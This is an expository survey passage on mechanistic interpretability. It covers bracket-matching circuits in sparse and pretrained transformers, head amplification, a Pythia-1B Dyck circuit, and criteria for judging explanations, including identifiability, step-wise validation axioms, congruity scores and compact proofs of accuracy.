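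Samples can also mislead when one feed-forward function follows another. If attention averages the first function's outputs before the second receives them, tracing each output separately through the second function and averaging afterwards can give a different result. For example, suppose the first function outputs 1 and 3, and the second squares its input. The network squares their average, 2, to get 4, while tracing them separately gives 1 and 9, which average to 5. The method therefore issues a warning when it encounters this arrangement, because the displayed inputs and outputs may not describe what the network does.

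## Bracket matching in models trained on text and code

Each network in the earlier cases was trained on only one language. A model trained on text or code learns to match brackets alongside thousands of other things, and may use the same heads and neurons for many of them. Unlike the tokens in the earlier cases, one of its tokens can hold several characters, such as `))`.

### A depth counter in a model of Python code

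In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make such a model readable by training it with nearly all its weights at zero. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many numbers.

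The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% on the right token) with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. Each part of a circuit is very small, such as a single neuron or one number in a head's query. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python equally well. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the model needs them.

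In one task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with three steps. The embedding of `[` first writes a signal to the residual stream. A head in layer 2 then attends equally to all tokens so far and averages this signal. Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the average into a yes-or-no result, using an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention. If all *n* tokens have the score *s* and the sink has the score *b*, the share left for the tokens is

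$$\frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + e^{b}}.$$

The score *s* grows with the average from layer 2. In a flat list, *s* is far below *b*, so the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, *s* is far above *b*, and the head raises the probability of `]]`.

Huang and colleagues' bracket networks also count by averaging, but they subtract closing brackets and adjust for the string's length. The circuit in the Python model, as the team describes it, detects only opening brackets and compares their average with a fixed threshold.

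| List | Tokens so far | Opening brackets | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Nested, longer | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even before pruning. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets earlier in the file would cause errors. A code comment containing such brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`.

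These predictions are good evidence for the averaging step, but they don't show whether the model counts depth or just opening brackets, because an unmatched opening bracket raises both. Putting matched pairs such as `[]` in the comment would distinguish these possibilities, since matched pairs raise only the number of opening brackets.

Dense models of similar capability also made errors on long lists. These errors are weaker evidence that dense models use the same circuit, because a model can fail on long inputs for other reasons, as the flip-flop experiments showed.

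The short description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers found, and they merged some seemingly redundant parts by hand. The six channels they described have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. They also think full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

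A circuit for closing quotation marks is closer to the stack-top attention of small bracket models. One neuron marks the opening quote and another encodes whether it is single or double. A later head attends to the marked token and copies its type. This is simpler than matching nested brackets, because the head doesn't have to determine which of several open items to close first.

At a fixed total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts Python less well. Larger models can have smaller circuits and predict better, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. To explain existing dense models, the researchers trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. Changing a feature in a sparse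 model then changed the dense model's output in the expected direction, but they tried this only on quotation marks and colons.

### Reliable and unreliable heads

Rai et al. (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven ordinary pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt is a comment asking for a number to be printed, followed by unfinished code. After `print(str(str(454`, for example, the model has to produce the single token `)))`. All seven models almost always succeeded when the answer had one or two parentheses, but many failed on longer answers.

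| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

The newest of these models date from 2023, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how current models perform. The task is also simpler than Dyck-1, since the example prompts contain no closing parentheses and a model only has to count the opening ones.

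A model's final token scores are approximately the sum of the contributions from its attention heads and neurons. Rai et al. examined which tokens each component promotes and measured its recall (how often it promotes a token when that token is correct) and precision (how often the tokens it promotes are correct). Most components scored low on both. A few had high recall, but none had high precision, so even the useful ones tend to promote wrong tokens along with the right one.

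Components that each promote several tokens can still produce the right answer together. If one head promotes `))` and `)))` equally, and another promotes `)))` and `))))`, their sum favours `)))`. Adding outputs can also produce the wrong answer. GPT-2 XL has 15 heads that are accurate on four parentheses, yet the model never gets that case right. Rai et al. conclude that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones.

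To test this, they ranked the heads by a combination of precision and recall and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a constant. They used the same heads for all four versions of the task. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, an exception the researchers could not explain. Amplifying feed-forward neurons helped much less.

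The right answer was therefore available inside these models. The experiment provides weaker evidence about what outweighed it, because Rai et al. amplified the reliable heads but did not suppress the unreliable ones. Amplifying a head also changes the input to every later layer, so some of the improvement may come from those changes.

The models also have redundant heads. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two disjoint sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. Ablating one head could therefore have little effect even if that head does the task well. Conversely, amplifying a head may hurt performance even if the computation depends on it. GPT-2 Medium reached about 100% on four parentheses with ten amplified heads, but fell to 4% when the researchers also amplified five heads that activation patching had identified at earlier positions.

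Rai et al. checked for side effects with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 amplified heads, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. Llama2 is the most informative case, since it had been almost always wrong on four parentheses. The GPT-2 models, which include those with the largest improvements, solved no HumanEval problems before amplification, so the benchmark can't detect harm to them. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

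Heads can also make conflicting contributions in small models. In Chan and colleagues' parentheses classifier, for example, one head sometimes pushed towards the wrong answer. But that classifier has only six heads, and the researchers could propose a role for most of them. Rai et al. considered it impractical to explain the many separate mechanisms in their seven models, so it remains unknown how any of the heads in those models obtains the number of open parentheses. Only one of those heads, in CodeLlama, was accurate on all four versions of the task.

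### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests the pretrained model Pythia-1B on the same task as many of the small networks, predicting closing brackets in Dyck strings. The strings were Dyck-(2, 10) and Dyck-(4, 16), with spaces between the brackets. With four bracket types, the model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. This figure understates its ability to match brackets, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets that were also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

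Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues used ablation, probes, attention patterns and path patching to identify a five-stage circuit made up of 26 of them.

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | All of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | Feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
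| Read the required type | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | Feed-forward block of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | Feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 |

The researchers modelled the stack's contribution to the residual stream as a sum with one term for each open bracket:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(o_i + e_{i,\,\text{type}(i)}\right),$$

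where *d* is the depth, $o_i$ marks the *i*th place in the stack as occupied and $e_{i,\,\text{type}(i)}$ encodes the type of bracket there. With six places and four types, this code takes up 24 directions. It resembles Wen and colleagues' solution for small networks, which also sums vectors for the unclosed brackets.

Removing these directions from the eight components that update the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This test is more thorough than removing a single direction.

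Ji and colleagues restricted 24 components to the directions for the current token, the stack, the position and the answer. This preserved 76% of the difference in score between the correct closing bracket and a wrong one, so these four variables don't account for everything the circuit does.

Pythia-1B differs most clearly from small models in how it looks up the matching bracket. In Sharma and colleagues' networks, one head puts nearly all its attention on the top of the stack. In Pythia-1B, the head in layer 14 attends most to the matching bracket in only about 18% of cases, and other heads also contribute to the lookup. Some components also lower accuracy, since removing the answer directions from any one of the last three feed-forward blocks raised it by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

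Another difference is redundancy, which changed during training. After 32,000 of the 143,000 training steps, ablating all eight heads of layer 0 together lowered the score difference by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the sum of the individual effects was 1.33.

The team also tested the stack directions on 177 closing brackets in natural contexts. Removing them lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%, and from 60.1% to 20.9% on a matching set of artificial strings. Directions found with artificial strings therefore affect accuracy in ordinary text too, but the model seems to depend on them less there.

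### Causal effects and constraints on the weights

Ji and colleagues also measured how far a component's weights can move before the model's predictions change. For a small change *u* in the weights, the average change in the predictions is approximately

$$K(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} F u,$$

where *F* is the Fisher matrix. Its eigenvalues $\mu_i$ give the steepness in different directions. A large eigenvalue means that even a small movement in that direction alters the predictions.

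Singular learning theory, which studies the shape of the loss around trained weights, summarises this steepness in a number called the local learning coefficient. In the quadratic approximation, the estimate for one component is

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\tau r^2 \mu_i}{1 + \tau r^2 \mu_i},$$

where *r* sets how far the weights may move and τ how strongly the estimate favours weights that preserve the predictions. When $\tau r^2$ is small, *q* is nearly proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. When it is large, *q* comes closer to counting the constrained directions, because each steep direction contributes almost one half, however steep it is.

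The researchers used rank correlations to compare these measures with the effect of ablating each component. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the components or checkpoints in the same order. For changes during training, they also adjusted for the model's loss, weight size and training step.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| *q* and ablation effect at the end of training, artificial strings | 0.64 |
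| The same in natural contexts | 0.16 |
| Changes in the eigenvalue sum and in the component's own ablation effect | 0.51 |
| Changes in the eigenvalue sum and in the median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
| Changes in the count and in the ablation effect, 26 circuit components | 0.09 |
| The same for the other 118 components | 0.47 |

On artificial strings, the two approaches agree moderately well about which components matter at the end of training. During training, a component's eigenvalue sum follows the typical ablation effect across the model almost as closely as it follows that component's own ablation effect, so the agreement mostly reflects a trend that all the components share.

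The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracks the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the number of constraints and the size of an effect. Suppose a component has one weight, θ, and adds *s*θ to the output. This weight is one constrained direction for any nonzero *s*, but the effect of setting it to zero grows with *s*². If the circuit's components mainly grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, the count barely changes.

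Another geometric measure is how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly. Its changes during training had a correlation of 0.97 with those of ablation. This close agreement is unsurprising, because shrinking an output slightly is a weak form of ablation.

Measuring components one at a time also misses redundancy, whatever the method. For the eight heads of layer 0, changes in the total of the eigenvalue sums correlated at 0.71 with changes in the total of the separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating all eight together.

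The low correlation in natural contexts is the main reason not to use these measures in place of interventions. Among attention heads alone, the correlation in those contexts was negative. However, the natural sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings. A larger set of brackets from real code, with a circuit identified on the same data, would show whether the disagreement comes from the measure or from the small sample.

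## What makes an explanation satisfactory

Anyone can compute a trained transformer's output on any string from its weights, so an explanation has to offer something that the weights don't. It may be short enough for a person to follow, or use variables that people understand, such as depth. It may let a researcher predict how the network will behave on new inputs, or prove that the network will rarely make mistakes.

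*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) draws on a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and their activities and shows how their organisation produces a phenomenon. Such an explanation is useful because it shows what to change to get a different result. The definition leaves open how to check a proposed mechanism and whether a network has only one.

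### How many explanations pass the usual tests

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

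There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks that both results are true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks that at least one is true.

| A | B | A or B | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
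| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output but have different intermediate values, so a test of the network's internal values ought to distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates whose values were consistent with each neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

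One neuron can have several interpretations because the researcher has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron is an "or" gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an "and" gate if it is between 1 and 2.

The team also started from the two algorithms in the table and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each candidate by activation patching, making the same swap in the algorithm and checking whether the outputs agreed. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

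Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

These counts may overstate the problem for formal languages. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little evidence to rule out a wrong interpretation. Bracket strings provide far more evidence, but richer inputs don't necessarily leave only one explanation. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

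Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. For practical purposes, an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behaviour and shows how to control it, even if another would do equally well. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This argument is weaker when explanations have only been shown to agree on the tested inputs. They may disagree on others, such as much longer strings, and then at most one can be right.

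Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough if uniqueness does matter, because it could mean rejecting a completely different algorithm just for using one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They see more promise in stricter causal criteria, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving any component out. They suggest this as a direction for research, and their counts don't show how many explanations these criteria would eliminate.

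### Circuits that change with the inputs and the comparison

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can extract a circuit several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) does this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model must then produce the target word.

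The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and from a mixture weighted by frequency. They extracted three circuits from every model for each of these five conditions, 75 in all. The extraction algorithm goes through the model's connections, replaces their values with values from an altered prompt, and removes the connections for which this hardly affects the output.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so a researcher might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

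Tests of what the circuits do gave little support for that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The method found differences in both structure and function in these models.

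However, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

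Nearly all of these circuits would pass the usual tests of a good explanation. In the four larger models, each circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band, and removing it eliminated almost all of that accuracy. These tests show that a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, but not that it is the only possible circuit. They can also be too lenient, because many studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones. Here, doing so raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

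How circuits are compared can also determine the conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary transformer with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections, and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

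The overlap between the heads selected in the two transformers was 0.666, but nearly all of it came from how the heads were numbered. Many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

Claims about circuit size were more stable. Sheng and Fu also compared groups of transformers that began reinforcement learning from different starting points. The ranking of the groups by circuit size stayed the same when Sheng and Fu repeated the extraction or represented each head's queries and keys separately, but for one kind of circuit it changed when they allowed less loss. A researcher may therefore have good evidence that one circuit is larger than another without knowing exactly which components belong to either.

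### Checking every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) proposes a stricter test, in which an explanation must match the network at every step as well as in its final answer. The test treats the explanation as a program and divides the network into the same number of steps. At each step *i*, a function $\alpha_i$, much like a probe, translates activations into the program's variables, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates them back.

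They then set four requirements, which they call axioms.

| What has to match | Program run from the beginning | One program step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | After every step, the program's variables equal those read from the network | Given the variables read from the network, each step produces those read after the next part of the network |
| Output | Replacing the network's computation up to any step leaves its answer unchanged | Replacing any single step leaves its answer unchanged |

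Each requirement may fail on at most a small share ε of inputs. For example, the one in the upper left is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(N_{1:i}(x)) = P_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $N_{1:i}$ and $P_{1:i}$ are the first *i* steps of the network and the program. Testing the steps separately is not enough, because their errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on 2% of inputs, the whole program may fail on up to 40%. Palumbo and colleagues also point out that causal scrubbing compares outputs and doesn't directly check intermediate variables.

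The approach was tested on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q" and "q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The transformer was 99.76% accurate.

According to the proposed explanation, the first layer gathers each clause at the position of its second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The transformer answers "satisfiable" if at least one of these neurons is active. The clauses read from the first layer were correct for every test formula when the order of the two variables within a clause was ignored.

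Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent a neuron becoming less active when a certain assignment satisfies the formula. The table gives upper confidence limits on the error rates. An error in the middle column means the description was wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons.

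| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons | Wrong about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Someone who checked only the answers would choose the lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately. The lists probably do better on answers because they solve 2-SAT correctly. If together they cover all 32 assignments, the resulting program makes no mistakes, so it disagrees with the transformer only on the roughly 0.24% of formulas that the transformer gets wrong. Match accuracy has the same weakness when used to test programs extracted from networks.

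The main drawback of this approach is that the result depends on the translations, which the researcher has to choose. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active when its activation was above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this amplification, the decision trees' error rate on the answers rose from about 1% to 25%.

With continuous values, the researcher also has to decide when two values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a network that performs modular addition. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but failed completely when they instead rounded the values of one step to one decimal place. The more lenient rule reasonably ignores differences that have no effect, but it also makes the check on internal values more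 like another check on outputs.

### When two networks share an explanation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines whether two networks work the same way, without requiring a description of how either works. Its principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Since nobody can examine every such network, Sun and Toneva create variants of the two they want to compare by altering components outside each network's circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If networks A and B use the same algorithm, A should be about as similar to B as to its own variant.

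The comparison runs for *n* rounds. In each round, the pair gets one point if A is closer to its own variant than to B, and another if B is closer to its own variant than to A. With *s* points in total, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the networks share an algorithm, each network should be closer to its own variant in about half of the comparisons, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

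To test the score, the researchers wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four programs sort the numbers and two count them. They built 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 among sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score could therefore distinguish networks with nearly the same outputs.

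They also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies had also found a difference between the families. Such comparisons are useful because if a small model uses the same algorithm as a large one, researchers only need to explain the small one.

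However, a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm. In pretrained models, the method also needs a known circuit to determine which components are safe to alter, so uncertainty about the extracted circuit carries over to the score. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 when compared with its identification of parts of speech, slightly above the average for programs that all sort numbers.

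### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

Tests on a sample of inputs can't rule out failures on other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same bound.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

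The most direct proof runs the transformer on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the transformer works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 5, 20, 63, 40, this proof only checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 63, 40 and 20, 20, 63, 40. If the transformer is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

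Even shorter proofs simplify parts of the transformer according to the explanation and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, with a tighter way of adding limits | 2 million | 70.2% |
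| The same without the tighter way | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on how well the proof uses the explanation. The tighter method separates a quantity's average from its small variations, so the proof needs worst-case assumptions only for the variations.

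The great strength of this standard is that a wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false. Gross and colleagues found evidence that more faithful explanations give stronger guarantees. Some of their proofs assume that attention scores depend mainly on the size of the number being read. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were stronger for transformers that fit this assumption more closely.

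*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it. Wu and colleagues used the same standard in the dispute over how networks multiply group elements.

A drawback of proofs is that they have to allow for errors that may never occur together. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for the errors reinforcing one another, so its guarantee became worthless even though the actual error was much smaller. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, an explanation could be correct and useful without allowing a short proof.

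It is also unclear how well the method would work on larger networks. These transformers had no layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### The right level of description

To apply any of these standards, a researcher must first decide what to describe, such as single connections, attention heads or steps of an algorithm. Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description is correct for every purpose. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the lower level is no more real than the higher one.

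They therefore object when Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving networks "at their joints", as if each network had one natural division into parts. The best division for controlling a network's output may differ from the best one for understanding how it generalises.

The copying circuits in the Pythia models have different connections, but they may all copy a word by the same procedure. A researcher who wants to cut particular connections needs a list of them, but a general description of the procedure is enough to find out whether the model copies rare and common words in the same way.

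But choosing a level of explanation can't settle every disagreement. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the type of explanation, and the two XOR algorithms still passed the same test. Because these are competing explanations at the same level, a researcher has to find further evidence or accept that the available tests don't distinguish them.

Williams and colleagues accept explanations at several levels, but they still expect researchers to show that the parts they identify have a causal role in the network's behaviour. They also recommend studying unusual inputs and patterns of failure.
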